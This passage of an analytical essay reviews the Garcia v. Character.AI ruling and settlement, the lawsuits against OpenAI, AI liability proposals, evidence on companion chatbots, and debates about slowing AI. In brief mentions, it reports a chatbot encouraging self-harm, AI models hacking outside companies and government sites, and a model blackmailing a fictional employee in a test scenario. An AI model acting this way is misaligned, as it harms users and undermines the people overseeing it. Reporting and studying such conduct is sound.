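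The line is much less clear for human-like design. A chatbot can stutter or insist that it is a person only by producing words, yet Conway listed human mannerisms among the design choices. She also reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". A plaintiff could say this of nearly any harmful conversation with a chatbot, since every reply depends on the system's design. If her reasoning extended that far, her exception for ideas and expressions would cover almost nothing.

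Conway allowed the claims against Google to continue, relying partly on allegations that its employees had studied the dangers of such models. Goldman pointed out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not at that stage consider evidence of what Google had done about those concerns after 2021. Conway also provisionally kept the founders in the case. They could renew their objection to the court's jurisdiction after Garcia had had 90 days to gather evidence. One of them renewed it in August 2025, and Garcia was still opposing it that December, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

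### Broader readings of the order

The Center and its allies described the ruling as a bigger victory than it was. In a joint statement with the Tech Justice Law Project, the Center said that AI systems "can, in fact, be considered products under the law", but it did not mention that the ruling applied only to this app and to claims about its design. In its case study, the Center also wrongly claims that the ruling "pierced the corporate veil", which means making owners answer for their company's acts. Conway had postponed deciding whether the founders could be held liable in this way.

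The judge found only that the defendants had not yet shown that chatbot outputs were speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, by Tech Justice Law, which is on Garcia's side, overstates this by saying she concluded that the outputs lack the human intent needed to count as speech. Courthouse News also overstated the ruling, reporting that she said large language models "are not speech".

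Conway's reasoning on speech drew criticism too. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, called it "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE supported an immediate appeal, warning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early decisions about a new medium can become defaults for decades. Two digital rights organisations, CDT and EFF, also backed an appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). On the other side, TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, had told Conway that a court needs a developed factual record before it can decide the speech question. That is a good reason for her caution, and a reason not to cite the order as though she had decided the question.

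### The settlement

The case did not produce the factual record. On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them", according to the filing quoted in LexisNexis' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. The agreement included Character.AI, both founders and Google. The same defendants settled four other cases, in Texas, Colorado and New York, according to ABC 17 News. Two Texas families had sued together in December 2024 (*Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act*, 2024), and the Montoya family had sued in September 2025. The parties did not disclose the terms. The deal still needed the court's approval, and Law360 described it as pending in late February. By then, an Orlando law firm was demanding a share of the fees.

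Because the case settled, no jury decided whether Character.AI's design was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Causation would have been difficult to decide, given his diagnoses and a therapist who at the time blamed social media. The settlement also left open whether a chatbot's output is speech. Other courts may find Conway's order persuasive, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind them. The order still had a large practical effect. Once most of the claims had survived, the defendants faced demands for internal documents and the prospect of a trial, and companies often pay to avoid both.

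### The suits against OpenAI

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT. They too brought claims for a defective product, negligence and wrongful death. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they challenged ChatGPT's design, alleging that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm.

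OpenAI published a blog post the same day listing safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. In its formal answer that November, it denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. It also said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

In its case study, the Center claims a consulting role in the Character.AI litigation but says only that this case "paved the way" for the OpenAI suit. The two cases are connected through their lawyers. The Tech Justice Law Project prepared the Raines' complaint against OpenAI with the law firm Edelson, and later told a California court that the complaint built "in large part" on the findings and claims of the Character.AI case. The Center's research may have reached the OpenAI litigation through the Project, but that would fall well short of taking part in it. The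 Project had left the Raines' case by mid-November 2025.

By then it had filed seven more suits against OpenAI with the Social Media Victims Law Center, all on 6 November. Four concerned deaths, and three came from people who said ChatGPT had made them delusional. The alleged defects were a memory that stored intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, flattery, a tendency to prolong conversations, and availability at all hours.

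Six of the seven users were adults, which makes these suits more ambitious than Garcia's. A company can respond to a claim about children by barring them, but adults are OpenAI's main customers, so a court that found these features defective would in effect require OpenAI to change ChatGPT for everyone. OpenAI can argue that an adult who chooses to confide in a chatbot needs less protection than a 14-year-old boy.

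In February 2026 a judge joined twelve of the California suits, including the Raines', into one coordinated proceeding (Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI had supported coordination and the Raines had opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The proceeding was still at an early stage in August, when a judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

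Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. That same day, Tech Justice Law (formerly the Tech Justice Law Project) filed four more private suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states therefore have less need to argue that a chatbot is a product, because a company can also mislead customers about a service. They also say that ChatGPT builds dependence by flattering users and imitating human emotion, a similar argument to the one Garcia's lawyers made two years earlier.

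### The Senate hearing and Character.AI's limits on minors

Garcia testified on 16 September 2025 at what the Center calls the first Senate hearing on harm from AI chatbots. In her written testimony, Garcia (2025) objected to a chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids", and she attached the company's motion to dismiss as an exhibit. Matthew Raine also testified. The Center lists the hearing among the effects of Garcia's case. That is fair for her own invitation, but the Raines' suit against OpenAI, filed only three weeks earlier, had also made news and may have contributed to the hearing.

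Six weeks after the hearing, Character.AI announced that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Until then, it would limit those conversations to two hours a day. The company also said it would introduce age checks, after Garcia had called the lack of them a defect. She told NBC News that the policy came "too late". No court had ordered the policy, which the company adopted about ten weeks before agreeing to settle. By then the company faced several lawsuits, an investigation by the Texas attorney general and attention from the Senate, and nobody outside it can say which of these led to the policy.

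## Policy proposals on liability, AI companions and the AI race

Megan Garcia's lawyers had to persuade a judge that a chatbot app is a product, because no statute says so. The Center proposed such a statute in 2024, in *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*. Its later proposals, *The AI Roadmap* (April 2026) and an *AI Legislative Guide* (2026), still include liability but cover much more.

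### The liability framework

Under the framework, courts would treat AI systems as products. A developer would owe damages, as a manufacturer does, when an unreasonably unsafe design or an inadequate warning caused harm. Courts would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if it took certain precautions, though an injured person could prove otherwise. The developer would have to test its system to a standard at least as strict as the risk framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and reduce the risks it found. It would also have to publish an "AI Data Sheet", modelled on the safety sheets for hazardous chemicals, with the system's intended uses, the sources of its training data, its foreseeable risks and the results of attempts to make it misbehave.

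All this applies only to "inherently dangerous" AI. The term covers the most capable general-purpose models, as well as systems used for listed purposes such as deciding who gets credit or health care, running critical infrastructure or influencing voters. Companionship is not on the list, even though the Center had warned of a race to intimacy the year before.

Suppose a company runs a companion app, and a 15-year-old user is seriously harmed. The framework would not apply if the company had trained its own small model, and the parents would have to rely on existing law, as Garcia did. If the company had instead substantially modified one of the most capable models, the framework would treat it as a developer. The parents would need to show that, when the company released the app, the likelihood and seriousness of the harm outweighed the burden of a safer design, including any loss of usefulness.

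The framework gives no figures for this test, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose the app has 400,000 teenage users and the company's tests suggest that one in 100,000 will come to serious harm. If a chatbot that never claims to love anyone would prevent half of those cases, the safer design would spare two teenagers. If a jury valued each injury at $5 million, the company should have adopted the design unless the added expense and the value of the lost usefulness came to more than $10 million.

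If the company had done its testing and published its data sheet, the presumption would help it less than one might expect, because the parents already had to prove that the design was unreasonable. The data sheet could even hurt the company if it listed emotional dependence as a risk, because the parents could use it to show that the company knew about the risk. NIST's framework is also voluntary guidance without a pass mark, so the two sides could argue at length about whether the company had met it.

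### The AI LEAD Act and the objections to it

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue AI developers in federal court. The Center welcomed the bill in *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*, although it is much tougher than the Center's own framework. It covers nearly all software that makes predictions or recommendations, so it would cover the companion app whatever model the app ran on. Read literally, it might also cover a mortgage calculator. Meeting safety rules could count in a developer's favour, but a court could still find its product defective, and for some defects the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". The company in the example could not use its terms of service to waive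 the parents' right to sue. It would also struggle to argue that the danger was obvious, since the bill presumes that risks are not obvious to users under 18.

The bill went to the Judiciary Committee the day the senators introduced it, and PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, still lists it there.

One objection is that liability could slow innovation. When Hawley held a hearing on AI liability in September 2026, most of his fellow Republicans stressed the need to keep up with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The bill's sponsors had already replied, in a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, that it does not prescribe the steps a company must take. That is true, but it means a cautious company might learn only from a jury whether it had done enough. The Center designed its presumption to reduce that uncertainty, but the bill leaves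 it out. The bill would also apply to harm from before it became law, which a legal summary in the National Law Review identifies as a possible due process problem. Compensating past victims may be fair, but a new law cannot change how a company designed a product it released in 2023.

The bill does not settle the free-speech objection either. Congress would declare that it was setting rules for products "without implicating expressive speech", but courts decide what the First Amendment protects, and the order in Garcia's case left the question open. Camille Carlton, the Center's policy director, argued on the podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future* that protecting chatbot output would begin legal personhood for AI, and that victims might end up suing the chatbot instead of the company. This doesn't follow, because Character.AI relied on its users' right to receive speech,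 and a book has that protection without being a person. A better reply is that the claims are about the app's design, which is the approach that worked for Garcia.

Companies also complain about a patchwork of state laws and want Congress to override them. By the end of July 2026, 16 states had indeed passed chatbot laws, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). In May 2025 the Center published a statement against a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, and Carlton has since said that companies "weaponized" the patchwork argument to stop all regulation. Her colleague Pete Furlong wants both state and federal laws, because states act faster and Congress can protect everyone. The AI LEAD Act follows this approach by letting states pass stronger protections.

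Other drafts in Congress would override state AI laws. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed doing so for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft that September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The Senate draft would force the Center to choose between a federal duty it has sought for years and the state laws it defends. It hasn't had to choose yet, because the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

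### Whether liability can reach catastrophic risks

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion takes a 0.1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion. Preventing the damage is therefore worth twenty times as much to society as to the developer. Liability could not be enforced at all after human extinction, because no one would be left to sue.

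The threat of a lawsuit works better for smaller disasters. Hawley called his hearing after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies and government websites. Such attacks have identifiable victims and, usually, a developer that can pay. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that criminal law could fall short because prosecutors may have to prove intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human offenders. He recommended strict liability, under which a victim need not prove that the developer was careless.

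The Center asks for more than liability in its later documents, which suggests that it also sees the limits of liability. The *AI Legislative Guide* calls for mandatory testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. It also says that Americans "don't need vast, complicated regulation", which fits a liability law better than a national testing regime. Even testing before release may come too late, since a powerful model can do damage while its developer is still working on it. At the hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems, proposed outside evaluations during development and internal use. His proposal is therefore better suited to catastrophic risks.

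### Human-like design and the evidence on companions

The Center opposes human-like design and argues that companies have a commercial motive for it. According to Carlton, people who feel attached to a chatbot talk to it more, their conversations help the company improve its models, and better models bring market dominance. Companies therefore build chatbots that speak in the first person, agree with the user and sometimes have a life story. In *Personifying AI Harms People and Protects Companies*, co-founder Randima Fernando calls the question of whether AI is conscious a "red herring", because AI can do harm either way.

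The Center is less consistent about what it would forbid. On its campaign page for *The AI Doc*, a 2026 film, it demands that AI "must not be designed to mimic humanity". The Roadmap proposes special protections for children and teenagers. *Preserving What Makes Us Human*, a report by a working group that the Center convened in April 2026, recommends prohibiting "dangerous and deceptive" human-like designs. The group's members, mostly from law, philosophy and policy, argued that friction, the effort and discomfort that relationships require, is part of what makes relationships valuable. Their wording is the easiest to defend, but someone would still have to decide which designs are dangerous.

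The Center also endorsed a framework that youth, family and consumer groups published in November 2025. It would restrict chatbots that "build relationships with users or otherwise behave in a human-like manner" to adults, according to Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025). This wording is broad enough to cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which behaves in a human-like manner even when explaining algebra and was teenagers' preferred "companion" in a British survey cited by JCOTS. Taken literally, the rule would bar the 64% of American teenagers who use general chatbots from doing so, unless companies built a less human-like version for minors.

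The *AI Legislative Guide* justifies such limits by claiming research already shows that "manipulative, human-like designs lead to negative outcomes". But when JCOTS reviewed the research, it found little evidence that design features cause emotional harm across the population, and only limited evidence of any kind about minors.

The best support for the Center comes from an experiment that JCOTS describes. Researchers assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different kinds of chatbot. People whose chatbot affirmed them uncritically found later conversations with humans more of an effort and were less satisfied with their real social lives. This causal evidence fits the working group's point about friction, but it concerns flattery, which a chatbot can supply without pretending to be a person.

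A trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI came closer to testing human-likeness itself (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). For four weeks, 981 adults used ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice. The expressive voice did not leave people lonelier than text did. People who used the chatbot more, whether by text or voice, ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not control how long anyone used it, so loneliness may have driven the use.

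Other findings are more alarming but are weaker evidence about design. One study examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had seriously harmed them. When a participant mentioned suicide, JCOTS reports, the chatbot argued against self-harm only 56.4% of the time, and almost 10% of the time it encouraged self-harm or helped with it. The researchers chose these people because they had come to harm, so the figures don't measure how often typical users come to harm. In a test using adolescent mental health emergencies, general chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. That is a good reason to keep companion apps away from teenagers in crisis, although weaker safety training could explain the gap as easily as a human-like manner.

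The evidence of benefit is no stronger. Some small studies found that chatbots reduced loneliness or depression over days or weeks. In one study of chatbots built for mental health treatment, symptoms improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three months.

JCOTS recommended legislation anyway, because some users have suffered extreme harm and companies hold much of the information that researchers need. It proposed that the law cover all chatbots, however they are marketed, and require companies to disclose more. For children, this is a sensible way to act under uncertainty. A ban on human-like chatbots for adults would need better evidence than anyone has yet produced. Some adults value them, and Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind judged in *All Too Human?* that the effects of human-like AI are often benign.

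### China and the calls to slow down

In the 2023 talk, Harris and Raskin answered the common objection that slowing AI would let China win. They said that reckless release would weaken American society and so help China. They also said that the Chinese government distrusted large language models too much to let the public have them, and that slower public release in the United States would slow China as well, because Chinese developers learned from what American companies released.

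The claim about the Chinese government was out of date within six months. At the end of August 2023, Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public with official approval. Later events fit the claim about copying better. In January 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. A developer cannot easily copy a model it cannot use, so slower release would have given Chinese developers less to copy.

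A slowdown by American companies would probably not have removed most of the competition from China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning system of the time, and let anyone download it. Alibaba, another Chinese company, has done the same with many of its Qwen models. Developers that can build such models have research of their own to draw on. American companies never tried slowing down, so it isn't known how much difference it would have made.

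The Center argues in its liability framework that America needs guardrails so that "the U.S. – not China" sets the world's standards. In his 2025 TED talk, *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*, Harris put less weight on winning. He warned of chaos if everyone gets powerful AI without responsibility and dystopia if a few companies or governments control it, and looked for a "narrow path" between them. He blamed the race on a belief that it is inevitable, and cited the nuclear test ban and the repair of the ozone layer as proof that countries can stop things that seem inevitable. The Roadmap's sixth principle calls for internationally agreed limits, on the grounds that AI beyond human control is in no nation's interest.

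That is a good reason for governments to want an agreement, but they would also need to detect cheating, which is harder with software than with nuclear explosions. Carlton has a simpler answer for the laws the Center mostly works on. She says most state bills regulate things like chatbots, and asks how a chatbot helps America compete with China. Her point is strong for companion apps but weaker for ChatGPT, because the same models also write code and do research, and subscriptions help pay for them.

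In September 2026 the heads of some of the largest AI companies themselves began asking for a slower pace. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned, warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Shares in AI companies fell worldwide after the executives spoke, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan. Fox News Radio's *A Race To Recklessness?* (2026) noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a collective effort, as one would expect from the 2023 talk's argument that no company could slow down alone. On 29 September executives signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding", Roll Call reported. The commitments are presumably unenforceable.

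Anthropic's warnings had drawn suspicion before. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from rivals. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company with billions of dollars can afford audits that might bankrupt a newcomer. But a rule that suits Anthropic may still be a good rule. The Center, which had no AI product to protect, asked for slower deployment in 2023. The charge is a better objection to particular clauses, such as how large a developer must be before the rules apply, than to slowing down.

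### *The AI Doc*

The Center's widest appeal for support since the 2023 talk came with *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell that opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Roher, about to become a father, asks experts whether AI will be the best or the worst thing to happen to his child. Harris and Raskin appear in the film. The producers decided to make a film about AI after watching "The AI Dilemma", according to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who reviewed the documentary for Techdirt and had earlier accused the talk of spreading panic.

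The film ends with Harris's call to action and a code that sends viewers to a campaign website. The Center's page for the film directs them to the Roadmap, a discussion guide and the "Human Movement", which it presents as a way for ordinary people to influence AI. On the podcast, Harris and Raskin described the movement so broadly that it is easy to join, but its achievements are hard to identify. They included employees who threaten to resign over mass surveillance, voters who question candidates, and a passenger who puts down a phone to smile at a baby.

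Weiss-Blatt's review, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, accuses the film of giving people who predict extinction the same standing as leading scientists, and of presenting Harris as a neutral figure between pessimists and enthusiasts. She points out that the Center received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups worried about existential risk. Raskin, by contrast, said on the podcast that the film represents all sides "not just fairly, but strongly".

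The film includes enthusiasts, critics who care more about present harms, and the heads of three leading AI companies, so Raskin is right about the range of voices. Weiss-Blatt is right about the ending, because the film takes a side when it closes by recruiting viewers for one participant's campaign. Viewers deserved to know about the grant, though it doesn't make Harris wrong.

Her factual corrections are uneven. One concerns an experiment in which Anthropic's model blackmailed a fictional employee. A speaker in the film says the model learned to do this on its own, but omits that the researchers worked through hundreds of prompts to build a scenario that produced it. The 2023 talk likewise presented a real result without its conditions. She also says it is false that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI, and lists the consumer, privacy and discrimination laws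 that already apply. Most of those laws govern how companies use AI and barely cover how a laboratory trains a powerful model, which was the subject of the remark.
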